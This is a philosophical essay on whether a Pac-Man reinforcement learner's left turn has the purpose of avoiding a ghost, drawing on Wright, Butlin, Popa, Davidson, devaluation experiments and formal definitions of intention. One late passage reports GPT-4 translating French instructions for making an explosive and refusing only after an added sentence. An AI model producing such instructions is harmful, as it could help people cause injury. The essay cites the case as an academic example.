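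For the Pac-Man agent, X is the tendency to turn left when a ghost is to the right, and Z is staying clear of the ghost. An observer can check the second condition by watching the agent play, but the first depends on what happened in training. In a simple example, turning right at a junction leads into a corridor containing a ghost. The agent can only move onward in the corridor, and being captured gives a reward of −500. The example has no step penalty or discounting, the learning rate is 0.5, and every Q-value starts at zero.

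The first time the agent goes right, its Q-value for "right" stays at zero, because the move brings no reward and the corridor's value is still zero. One step later the ghost catches it, and the Q-value for going onward falls to −250. In the next game, the target for "right" is the corridor's new value, so the Q-value for "right" falls to −125. The Q-value for "left" is still zero, so the agent now turns left.

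This meets Wright's first condition, though indirectly, because the value of "left" never changed. Training preserved a ranking of the two moves that depends on the difference between their results. Without a ghost in the corridor, the two values would have stayed equal.

Some moves have no such history. An agent that stores a separate value for every board has only the starting values for a board it never met in training, so no earlier result explains the move it makes there. On the etiological account that move has no purpose, even if it happens to take the agent away from a ghost. The recording that van Seijen and colleagues' agent replayed fails the behavioural test, but the agent kept it because those moves had cleared a level without a death, which gives the dodges a purpose on Wright's analysis. The agent also kept a pointless detour in the same recording, and the success of the whole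 run doesn't show which moves contributed to it.

Wright's analysis also covers cases where nobody would speak of a purpose. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. By Wright's conditions, the leak is there in order to poison people. One remedy, which Butlin takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is to count only certain kinds of history, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Unlike an accident with a hose, those processes can build up complex behaviour that reliably brings about a result. The Pac-Man agent's habits meet this stricter condition.

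### What learning has to do

Fred Dretske held that behaviour counts as action only when thought governs it, and he tried to explain how learning could bring that about. Butlin summarises Dretske's theory as three conditions: internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment; the system learns to produce behaviour of type B when it is in an R-state; and it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

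A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, it pecks at some, they taste good, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. The state already carried information about red pellets, and because of that information it now also controls what the bird does. For Dretske, this is what it takes for the state to represent red pellets, or for the bird to "think" that they are there.

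The Pac-Man agent with weighted features fits these conditions well. Its feature for ghosts one step away is R, the nearby ghosts are E, and training gives the feature a negative weight because captures tended to follow when it was active. The agent with a table meets the conditions separately for each board. The replayed recording doesn't meet them, because no state that correlates with a ghost's position controls Pac-Man's turns. A network trained on pixels must have some internal states that vary with the screen and control its moves, but those states may correlate better with something that usually accompanies ghosts than with the ghosts themselves.

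Dretske's account was challenged by Dennett, who objected that Dretske had not explained why the connection must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin answers that without the requirement of learning, thermostats would count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. He admits that this doesn't fully justify the requirement. Dretske also wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because a thing cannot be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had elsewhere discussed learning in artificial networks.

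Butlin mainly objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, satisfies them. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything and, like a heart, has a function without being an agent.

He locates the difference in the kind of training. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback after each picture specifies the correct answer for that picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner never receives the correct answer. It receives a reward and a new state, and the new state depends partly on what it did. To do well over a whole game it has to learn which moves lead to situations where it can earn more later. Butlin calls this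 sensitivity to instrumental value, and he makes it the mark of an agent. On his definition, an entity is an agent if and only if

1. it fits at least some of its outputs to its inputs, through a process that involves learning, and
2. information about how its outputs affect its later inputs influences this process, which functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction.

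The junction with the corridor shows what the second condition requires. Turning right did no immediate harm. Its Q-value fell only because the loss in the corridor passed back to the move before it. With a discount factor of zero, the loss would not have passed back, the Q-value for "right" would have stayed at zero, and the agent would have had no reason to prefer left.

An agent need not predict anything to meet the condition. Butlin includes Monte Carlo control, a method that averages the total reward that followed each move and never represents which state the move led to. He excludes systems that learn which of several levers gives the most reward, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation. He also excludes programs that plan with a model their programmer supplied, because they don't learn. So the Stanford search agent isn't an agent in his sense, even though it looks ahead,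 while the Q-learner with a table is one. This follows from treating purposes as dependent on an agent's history, though it seems the wrong way round if one thinks they depend on foresight.

The strongest test of Butlin's view is a network that copies an agent's moves. Engineers could record every move of a trained Pac-Man agent and use supervised learning to train a second network to reproduce them. If they succeeded, the two networks would play identically. Butlin holds that only the original is an agent, because its training depended on the results of its moves, while the copy's training depended only on whether its output matched the recorded moves. He accepts that instrumental value still explains the copy's moves indirectly, since it explains the moves in the training data.

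That concession weakens his verdict. Wright's analysis depends only on why the habit is there, and the copy has it partly because turning left kept the original clear of ghosts. The explanation "to avoid the ghost" is also just as useful as before for predicting the copy's moves.

Butlin's view is more persuasive for agents whose training has ended. A finished policy can no longer learn, but its moves still result from its training, so he counts it as an agent. By the same reasoning, a policy becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

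Butlin has since argued, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of the environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A model-free Pac-Man agent would therefore act, but not for reasons in this sense. In his forthcoming chapter "Desire in AI", according to the summary on his PhilPeople page, he considers arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems, including those that learn from reward.

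Butlin's 2022 article attributes goals to agents only in the sense that their moves are subject to a standard of success, which for a reinforcement learner is cumulative reward. He says that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what distinguishes an animal's goal-directed behaviour from its habits. So his argument supports the claim that the left turn had some goal, but it doesn't yet establish that the goal was to avoid the ghost.

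### Purposes that come from people

On a rival version of the view, the purposes belong to the person who chose the reward. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that an AI system may find its own ways to achieve a goal, and may set intermediate goals, but that these are sub-goals of what its designers and users want. An animal's goals, such as survival and reproduction, come from its biology, whereas an AI system's goals come from a project that people are carrying out. She grants such systems a minimal kind of agency because they act according to a goal, but holds that the goal isn't theirs.

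Her main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and, when the signs are ambiguous, overestimates the risk of self-harm. Nobody could explain this choice from the program's workings alone, without knowing that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. The designers of one Pac-Man agent described earlier subtracted 500 points for a collision so that the agent would learn to avoid ghosts early. Here the designers' purpose and the effect that training preserved are the same. The team behind DQN, by contrast, did not tailor it to any one game, so if anyone's purpose lies behind its response to a ghost, it is the general one of scoring well or testing a learning method.

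The purposes given by training and design can also conflict. In the earlier example with one distant pellet left, walking into a ghost was the best move under the designer's own reward. A designer who wanted the agent to clear the maze would call this a failure, even though it succeeds by the standard used in training. Popa discusses a similar failure, in which a Mars rover learns its own ways of exploring and falls into a hole. The fall defeats the purpose of exploring the planet, so the designers should take responsibility for it and improve the design.

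Popa is concerned with responsibility, and what people wanted is a reasonable starting point for that question. But where a goal came from doesn't determine whose it is. Farmers bred sheepdogs for human purposes, yet it still seems right to say that the dog is trying to keep the flock together. Popa could reply that the dog, unlike the program, has biological goals of its own. That reply assumes that natural selection can give a creature its own goals while training cannot, which Butlin denies. The two accounts of the left turn are best treated as answers to different questions. The designers' goals explain why anyone built an agent that would learn to avoid ghosts, while the history of training explains why this agent turns left here.

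### Which effect was the turn for?

Each time a ghost caught the agent in training, the agent lost reward and a coloured shape touched the yellow disc on the screen. Each time the agent ate a pellet, it gained reward and a dot disappeared. Training favoured avoiding capture and eating pellets, however these events are described, so the training history seems to support several purposes equally well.

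Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the example of a frog. A frog snaps at any small dark moving thing, including a lead pellet that an experimenter throws past it. Its ancestors survived because most of the small dark moving things around them were flies. This history is consistent with describing the frog's visual signal as meaning "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Jerry Fodor concluded that evolutionary history cannot settle which description is correct. Cappelen and Dever (2021) report his objection in *Making AI Intelligible*. If all and only flies are small, dark flying things, then detecting flies and detecting small, dark flying things seem to be the same function from a biological point of view.

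Ruth Millikan looked at what the frog does with the signal. Snapping and swallowing fed the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed food, so the signal means "food", and a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander looked instead at what the detector contributes. It helps to feed the frog by responding to small dark moving things, so the signal means "small dark moving thing", and the detector is working properly when the frog swallows the pellet. Fodor proposed a test that doesn't rely on evolution. A frog would go on snapping at dark specks if there were no flies, but it would not snap at a fly that didn't look like a speck. The response to flies therefore depends on the response to specks and not the other way round, which supports reading the signal as "speck".

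Each approach yields a question that one can ask about the Pac-Man agent.

| Philosopher | Question about the left turn | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What had to be there for turning away to help? | A ghost |
| Neander | What does the mechanism behind the turn respond to? | The pattern on the screen that it picks out |
| Fodor | Which response would remain without the other? | The response to the pattern, if the agent turns away from it even when there is no ghost |

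The three philosophers differ over what an internal signal represents, but they could all agree that the frog's snapping is for getting food. Likewise, the left turn may be for avoiding the ghost even though the agent responds only to a patch of colour. If so, saying that the agent turned left to avoid the ghost gives the right purpose, but it would mislead a listener who took it to mean that the agent recognises ghosts.

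Reward is a rival of a different kind, because avoiding the ghost was a means to it. The heart's pumping also helped animals to leave offspring, and biologists still say that the heart is for pumping blood, since every useful organ helped animals to leave offspring and pumping is what the heart in particular contributed. Similarly, every habit that training preserved for its effects raised reward, or seemed to. "In order to get reward" therefore doesn't distinguish the left turn from the eating of a pellet, and "in order to avoid the ghost" does. (Whether reward is nonetheless the agent's only real goal is the claim of a separate view.)

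Engineers can also train new Pac-Man agents in altered games, whereas biologists can't rerun the frog's evolution with pale flies. In one game, the ghosts could look the same but do no harm. In another, something that looks quite different could do the harm. If agents learn to turn away only in the second game, then the harm, rather than the ghosts' appearance, explains the habit. This result is largely predictable from the program, which registers a capture by comparing positions and then subtracts the points. Fodor's objection is therefore weaker here than in biology. Finding out which cue a particular agent relies on still takes experiments on the trained agent.

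### Letting history decide what the states are about

Cappelen and Dever think that looking inside the network is the wrong way to find out what an AI system's states are about. They compare it to looking for a banknote's value in its atoms or threads. The value depends on how people use the note, and they think what a state is about similarly depends on the system's history and surroundings. This position, called externalism, is well established for human language. Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, because a chain of speakers connects the speaker's use of the name to Feynman.

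Cappelen and Dever propose that training determines what a machine's outputs refer to, since no one introduces a machine to a word in quite that way. In their example, an imaginary program called SmartCredit rates borrowers. It trains on cases that people have labelled as high or low risk, and it scores well when it matches the labels. They suggest that this training makes its outputs refer to the property of being high risk, however obscure its calculations are.

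The problem with the frog also arises here. Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. The training could have anchored SmartCredit to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of A, B and C. Cappelen and Dever recommend that, where their theory leaves such choices open, we choose the option that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge.

Cappelen and Dever developed their principle for a program with labelled examples, and a Pac-Man agent has none. The natural extension is that the game's rules and rewards fix what the agent's states are about. A player who hears "it is avoiding the ghost" learns something about the game, so the principle would favour "ghost" over "patch of colour". For an engineer testing the agent on altered screens, "patch of colour" might be more informative. What the agent's states are about would then depend partly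 on who is interpreting them and why. Cappelen and Dever accept that interests play a role at this level. Their principle is a sensible guide to which explanation to give, but it is harder to accept as a test of which explanation is true.

They also describe how far a trained system can end up from what its trainers intended. Training a stop-sign detector establishes only that it responds to some property, S, that most of the training pictures of stop signs had and most of the others lacked. A change that no person would notice can remove S from a picture of a stop sign or add it to a picture of something else. The detector's response to such a picture is a mistake if its history makes its output about stop signs, but not if its output is about S. An agent that turned away from a harmless red wall would raise the same question, and calling the turn a mistaken attempt to avoid a ghost would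 not help predict when it would next turn away.

### The finished policy in a different game

The etiological account gives its most distinctive answers when someone moves a trained policy to a game that it did not train on. In a version of Pac-Man where touching a ghost earns 200 points, the old policy would still turn away and miss those points each time. On the etiological account, the turn is still for avoiding the ghost, because that is why the policy acquired the habit, and the new scoring doesn't change that history. Similarly, newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea. Near a town they may crawl towards the street lamps instead, but their crawling is still for reaching the sea. If the policy resumes training in the new game, the old habit will fade, and whatever replaces it will have a purpose that comes from the new rewards.

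The account explains less when the new game shares nothing with the old one. A network that learned Ms. Pac-Man will output a joystick move for any screen, including one from a game about shooting down spaceships. Training still produced its weights, but no earlier success with a similar screen explains the move. On this account, the move therefore has no purpose in the new game, even if it happens to dodge a missile. In intermediate cases, such as new mazes, faster ghosts or different colours, whether a move has a purpose depends on whether it comes from the habit that training preserved. On Popa's view, by contrast, a new user can bring a new purpose. For example, if a teacher runs the policy in the wrong game to show her students how it fails, its bad moves serve her purpose.

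Copying a policy raises a similar question. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network that learned to recognise ducks in Oslo and a copy emailed to Austin. The copy has seen no ducks, and they leave open whether its outputs are about ducks. Wright's analysis suggests that an exact copy does at least inherit the original's purposes, just as a newborn animal's heart is already for pumping blood. Cappelen and Dever find it harder to say what happens when a second program adjusts the network's weights to pick out a different species, using only a description of that bird's colouring. A Pac-Man policy that an engineer edited by hand to approach ghosts would be a similar case. Training could not explain why it approaches them, and any purpose this had would have to come from the engineer.

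## The view that a purpose requires a represented goal

On a third view, the Pac-Man agent turns left in order to avoid the ghost only if something in the agent represents the ghost, or the prospect of capture, and the agent turns left because of that representation. A history of captures can explain how the agent came to turn left at certain junctions, but on this view it is not enough to make avoiding the ghost the purpose of the turn.

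The main argument for this view comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 account of human action. Davidson pointed out that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a woman crosses the road. She wants bread from the bakery on the other side, and she also wants to avoid a colleague who is walking towards her. Either reason would make sense of her crossing, but she may have acted on only one. For Davidson, a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to cross.

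Similarly, an onlooker who points to the ghost on the right has given a reason for turning left, but not necessarily the agent's reason. By Davidson's standard, the agent would need something like a desire not to be caught and a belief that going left will prevent it, and both would have to help cause the turn. Instead of storing the two separately, a Q-learner merges how likely capture is and how bad it is into a single value for each action in a given state. At the junction with the pellets, going right was worth 18 − 50*p*, where *p* is the chance of capture, or −2 when *p* was 0.4. A penalty of 100 and a chance of 0.2 would give the same stored value.

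Bennett (1991) explains in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants. People can often find out one of these separately, but the Q-learner has neither a thought nor a want that could be found out separately.

A representation can cause an action without being the reason for it. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill imagines a man, Richard, who wants a subordinate to think well of him. He believes that she is very wealthy and that favouritism doesn't impress wealthy people, yet the thought of her wealth drives him to favour her. His belief that she is wealthy causes the favouritism but isn't his reason for it, because, given his other belief, it counts against favouring her. So if researchers found a ghost detector in a network and showed that it affected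 the left turn, they would still have to show that it did so through its bearing on whether the agent gets caught.

Davidson was writing about people, but in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) Bennett sets a lower standard, which animals without language can meet. Roughly, an animal has a goal if it does whatever it registers as a way of reaching that goal, where registering something is a simple forerunner of believing it. The animal must in some way register that the action leads to the result, but it doesn't have to deliberate. A single action can't show this, and in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* Bennett (1990) argues that observers can interpret an animal's behaviour only by studying how it responds to whole classes of sensory input.

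### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill thinks that philosophers have set the standard for purposive action too high or too low because they assume it is all of one kind. In his example, Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. Sarah likes lilies and also appreciates being given flowers of any sort, so two facts count in favour of the purchase. The philosophers he calls Mentalists, such as Davidson, hold that Ashwin's state of mind determines which fact was his reason. Those he calls Teleologists, such as Millikan, hold that the action's function determines it. On their view, if earlier gifts of lilies cheered people up because they liked lilies, and Ashwin buys lilies now because of those successes, his reason is that Sarah likes lilies.

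Butterfill argues that each side is right about a different kind of action. Some actions are "information-based but unreflective". For example, someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether they are trying to reach the door in time or to make the driver notice and wait. Other actions are done for reasons, meaning that the agent is aware of something as a reason for acting and acts partly because of that awareness.

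Butterfill argues that the Teleologist's model can't cover every case. In his example, a driver, Tom, overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom's action has a purpose, but it is irrational because he knows that it doesn't serve that purpose. A theory that finds an agent's reasons in the normal conditions for an action's success can't describe this, because those conditions always favour the action. Butterfill also argues, against the Mentalist, that rats act purposively although they probably can't think about reasons as reasons.

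The distinction rules out the most demanding version of the strict view. A Pac-Man agent doesn't reflect on its reasons, but neither does the person running for the bus. However, Butterfill doesn't count every useful response as an unreflective action. His runner wants to catch the bus and his rat wants sugar. He classes behaviour that associations alone can explain, with no aim of the animal's own, as a mere response. An experiment might settle whether the left turn is more than that.

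### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to separate goal-directed actions from habits. A typical experiment has three steps:

1. Teach a rat to press a lever for sugar solution.
2. Away from the lever, make the sugar worthless to the rat, for example by following a drink of it with an injection that causes illness.
3. Put the rat back with the lever, switch off the supply of sugar, and count how often it presses.

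The supply has to be off because the rat could otherwise learn from fresh experience that pressing now produces something nasty. Without that experience, it can tell that pressing has become pointless only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces sugar and that sugar is now bad. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat presses less from the start, and a habit if it carries on as before. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the same procedure for rats running through mazes, where it tests whether a rat that turns towards food is heading for the food or just making a learned turn.

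Satiety, like illness, can devalue a reward. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test, they were given 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another, on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour that the lever produced. Since they had filled up before both tests, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

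The philosophical use of such tests owes most to Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who proposed two criteria in 1990. An action meets the belief criterion if it depends on the animal's knowledge that the action brings about the outcome, and the desire criterion if it depends on the animal's wanting that outcome. Dickinson later combined the two in a definition that *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes. An action is goal-directed if a representation of the causal link between action and outcome interacts with a representation of the outcome's current value in a way that makes the action rational. Devaluation is relevant because the definition refers to the outcome's current value.

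Heyes and Dickinson (1995) explain in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* why well-adapted behaviour isn't enough evidence of belief and desire. Evolution has fitted animals to their normal surroundings, so their behaviour will look rational there even if no belief or desire lies behind it. Experimenters therefore have to test animals where actions no longer have their normal results. One of their examples is a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal precedes food. The pigeon pecks at the signal, although it doesn't need to peck to get the food. The experimenters then change the arrangement so that food comes only if the pigeon does not peck. Pecking now loses it the food, so the signal stops predicting food and the pecking dies away. Food then follows the signal again, which restarts the pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A bird that wanted the food and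 knew what pecking did would have stayed away from the signal once doing so had brought food.

The same argument applies to a trained policy, because training fits it to its game as evolution fits an animal to its habitat. Watching the policy avoid ghosts in the game it trained on can't show that it represents what it is avoiding.

The test can give misleading results. Heyes and Dickinson report that making hungry rats thirsty changes how they work for sugar solution only if the rats have previously consumed it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly classify the behaviour as habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the devaluation is too weak.

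Butterfill describes a rat that has become averse to sugar but keeps pressing the lever vigorously until it meets the sugar again, and then stops. He takes the vigorous pressing as evidence of purpose, because the rat doesn't yet know that it dislikes sugar and still wants it. Continued pressing is usually interpreted as a sign of habit instead. His argument does count against the theory that the rat presses because it links the lever with something it now finds aversive. But a simple habit, in which seeing the lever triggers pressing regardless of what follows, would also produce vigorous pressing at first. The better evidence for a purpose is that the rat stops so soon after one unpleasant encounter with the sugar, since a habit would normally fade more slowly.

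### The same test for Pac-Man

Turning left avoids capture, which is bad, so a version of the test for Pac-Man would have to make capture good. In the earlier example, the ghost is in the corridor to the right of the junction, capture subtracts 500 points, and the learning rate is 0.5. Suppose that after long training with some random moves, the learned values are −500 for going right at the junction, −500 for going onward in the corridor, and 0 for going left.

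The experimenters now change the game so that capture earns 200 points. They repeatedly start the agent inside the corridor until its value for going onward rises to 200. Then they put it back at the junction, switch off learning, and observe what it does.

A Q-learner with a table turns left at the junction. Its rule changes only the value of the move it has just made, and it did not turn right at the junction while learning in the corridor, so that move still has a value of −500. The agent cannot work out that going right leads to the corridor, where it has just learned that going onward brings reward. With learning switched on, two right turns at the junction would correct the mistake by raising the value to −150 and then to 25. But the agent would turn right only by accident, and if 5 per cent of its moves are random and half of those go right, two such turns would take about 80 visits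 to the junction on average. Shea (2008) similarly describes the human habit system as adjusting the values of actions only after considerable experience of failing to get the reward, whereas the goal-directed system responds to devaluation at once.

An agent that predicts the results of its moves at every step would turn right on its first visit. Its model already shows that turning right leads to the corridor and that continuing leads to capture, and the sessions in the corridor changed only how much reward it expects from capture. An agent that used a model to compute all its values before the game, and now looks them up, would turn left until someone let it recompute them. The agent therefore has to be using the model when it chooses, not just have had one at some point.

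The Q-learner with weighted features might appear to pass the test even though it predicts no more than the agent with the table does. It has a single weight for ghosts one step away, which it would revise in the corridor and apply everywhere. If a ghost stood next to the junction, the agent might turn towards it straight away, but only because it had learned a new response to nearby ghosts. To exclude this explanation, the experimenters could keep the ghost out of sight and train the agent to turn left when a lamp at the junction signals that a ghost is waiting on the right. They would leave the lamp out of the corridor sessions, so its weight would not change. The feature-based agent would then still turn left, while an agent that connected the lamp with a ghost and the ghost with capture would turn right.

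The power pellet acts as a devaluation test built into the game, because eating one changes the value of touching a ghost. An agent that immediately starts to chase ghosts may be responding to that new value, or it may have two habits, one for each ghost colour, learned over thousands of training games in which ghosts turned blue and touching them earned points. Only a test with a change that the agent did not train on at that junction can distinguish between these explanations.

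Failing the test shows that the turn doesn't depend on what capture is now worth to the agent. It doesn't show that the agent has no representation of the ghost. A network could detect ghosts reliably and still respond to them out of habit, as a person might flinch from a spider that he knows to be plastic. The strict view therefore gives different answers depending on whether a purpose requires a representation of the ghost or of getting caught. The feature-based learner has the former and lacks the latter. (A network trained by a model-free method might also learn to plan internally, and only experiments on particular networks can settle whether it does.)

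### What a concept of a ghost requires

A smoke alarm can distinguish smoke from clean air, but few people would say it has a concept of smoke. They would expect someone with that concept to draw conclusions from smoke, such as that there may be a fire. Similarly, a Pac-Man player with the concept of a ghost knows that a ghost behind a wall can't reach her on the next move, and that a ghost that leaves through the side tunnel is the same one that comes in on the other side.

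Davidson argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that it can have this concept only if it can interpret language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists two of his other arguments, the intensionality test and the argument from holism. The intensionality test concerns how a creature thinks of a thing. If a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak that is also the oldest tree in sight, there seems to be no answer to whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oak or up the oldest tree in sight. The argument from holism is that a belief about a tree depends on many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need soil, and we have no grounds for thinking the dog has those.

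By this standard, the Pac-Man agent cannot turn left in order to avoid a ghost, because it has no concept of a ghost. But a dog could not run in order to catch a cat either, and most people are far more confident that dogs do this than they are of any theory of concepts. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* takes a middle position, suggesting that animals can have reasons for action that are bound to a particular context, on what she calls islands of practical rationality. For these to be the animal's own reasons, they must form a connected whole and the animal must be able to make mistakes, but it need not be able to combine what it knows in one context with everything else it knows.

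The search agent comes closest to such an island, because it can make inferences about ghosts within the game and its assumptions about how they move can be wrong. The feature-based learner weighs ghosts against pellets, so its response to a ghost is not entirely isolated. But it can use the information that a ghost is near only to lower the value of a move, not to work out where the ghost will go. It therefore does more than distinguish ghosts from other things, but it still lacks a concept of them, even by Hurley's relaxed standard.

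A different challenge to the strict view is that its proponents look for the wrong concepts. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who lived around the seventh century, held that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. Someone who wants to drink may count quite different objects as cups, since any of them would serve that purpose. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) apply this idea to learning agents. They suggest that an agent represents its situation using concepts shaped by its goals, and that these concepts may not match anyone else's.

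Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, give the definition. An experience is a sequence of observations and actions. A goal $g$ is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, and $A \sim_g B$ means that the goal ranks $A$ and $B$ equally. The agent's states are then the groups of equally ranked distributions:

$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g,$$

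where $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of all probability distributions over finite experiences. They call these groups telic states, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

At the junction with the pellets, going right and going left were worth the same when the chance of capture was 0.2. For an agent whose only goal is a high expected score, the two prospects belong to the same telic state, although only one involves a ghost. Edible ghosts and fruit might also share a telic state. Such an agent would have concepts, but not necessarily the concept of a ghost.

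This is a fair warning against concluding that an agent has no concepts because researchers can't find a human one. But it doesn't justify the explanation of the left turn. If the agent's concepts don't separate ghosts from other sources of loss, "to avoid the ghost" describes the turn in the onlooker's terms, not the agent's. The theory also derives the states from a goal it takes as given, so using those states to establish that the agent has a goal would be circular.

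The evidence so far consists of goals that researchers inferred from behaviour. In the experiment that Amir, Niv and Langdon reanalysed, rats smelled an odour that signalled which of two wells would deliver sugar liquid, or that either would. One well gave more liquid or gave it sooner. Amir and her colleagues assumed that the goal was a weighted sum of three preferences (more liquid, shorter delays, and the right-hand well over the left) and found the weights that best fitted each rat's choices. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than for simulated animals that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. The fit shows which outcomes the rats' choices favoured, but not whether the rats represented those outcomes, which devaluation would test.

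### A formal definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a more exact version of the demand in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They start from the idea that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

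The full definition uses a causal model, which consists of the agent's decision, chance events, the agent's utility, and the ways in which each affects the others. A setting, written $e$, fixes all the background chances. The agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat{\pi}$ instead. It intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables $O$ in setting $e$ if three conditions hold:

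1. There is a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$ and, for each variable in $Y$, a set of settings. The settings for every variable in $O$ include $e$. Together these sets of settings make up $W$.
2. The alternative policy would be at least as good if, in those settings, the variables in $Y$ took the values that they have under $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{U} U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right].$$

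3. No smaller choice of variables or settings would satisfy the second condition.

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in question were guaranteed. The third condition excludes side effects such as Alice's car. The set $Y$ can be larger than $O$ because people sometimes act for several reasons, none of which would have been enough alone.

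Suppose that at the junction with the pellets, the ghost is alert in half the games and catches the agent in those games if it goes right. Going left is worth 8 and going right is worth 18 − 25 = −7, so the agent goes left. If going right were guaranteed not to lead to capture in the games with an alert ghost, it would be worth 18. Since 8 ≤ 18, the agent intended to avoid capture in those games. If going right still carried the risk of capture but also guaranteed the left-hand pellet, it would be worth −7 + 10 = 3. Since 3 is less than 8, getting that pellet was not enough to explain the turn. The definition thus distinguishes two purposes that an observer could not tell apart by watching that move alone.

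Ward and colleagues interpret the causal model that supplies these numbers as the agent's own beliefs about the world, since what people intend depends on what they believe. A model-free agent stores 8 and −7 but has nothing from which to derive the 18. Under their definition, the agent therefore does not intend to avoid capture, for the same reason that it fails the devaluation test.

Because researchers can rarely examine an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition. Let $\Gamma$ stand for the way the agent adapts, so that $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ is the policy it adopts in the environment $\mathcal{M}$. The agent intended the outcomes if guaranteeing them would change its policy:

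$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \ne \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi|W}}),$$

again with no more variables or settings than necessary. They apply this to CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. An agent that had trained with the coin always at the far end kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy.

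Whether the Pac-Man agent intended to avoid capture depends on what counts as the agent. If someone secretly makes capture impossible, a finished policy will keep turning left, while a policy newly trained in the altered game will go right. So the policy and its training process together intended to avoid capture, but the finished policy alone did not. The model that Ward and colleagues use treats the choice of a whole policy as one decision, which fits counting the training process as part of the agent. They prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs if the agent adapts optimally to every change and switches policy only for a strict gain. A finished Pac-Man policy falls far short of those conditions.

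An agent's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to its supposed purpose. GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that the behavioural definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. More plausibly, the added sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about. Similarly, a glass wall between Pac-Man and the ghost might change the agent's route just because the screen looks unfamiliar.

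### Habits and intentions

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that under the strict view, machines must meet a higher standard than people. They compare model-free agents to what psychologists call System 1, the fast and automatic side of human thought, and model-based agents to System 2, which is slow and analytical. Much of what people do comes from System 1, and much of that is intentional, as when a driver changes gear without thinking about it. Davidson himself wrote that people don't go through a process of reasoning whenever they act intentionally. Ashton and Franklin argue that if habits can be intentional, a model-free agent's lack of planning doesn't show that it has no intentions. They acknowledge that psychologists dispute the division into two systems.

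Ashton and Franklin take their definition of intention from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. On his account, someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't mention planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that the reward function can stand in for wanting. They argue that if training made an action more likely because it tended to bring about X, one could say that the agent acts on a belief that the action might bring about X. But they concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since a model-free agent doesn't know whether its action can bring about X.

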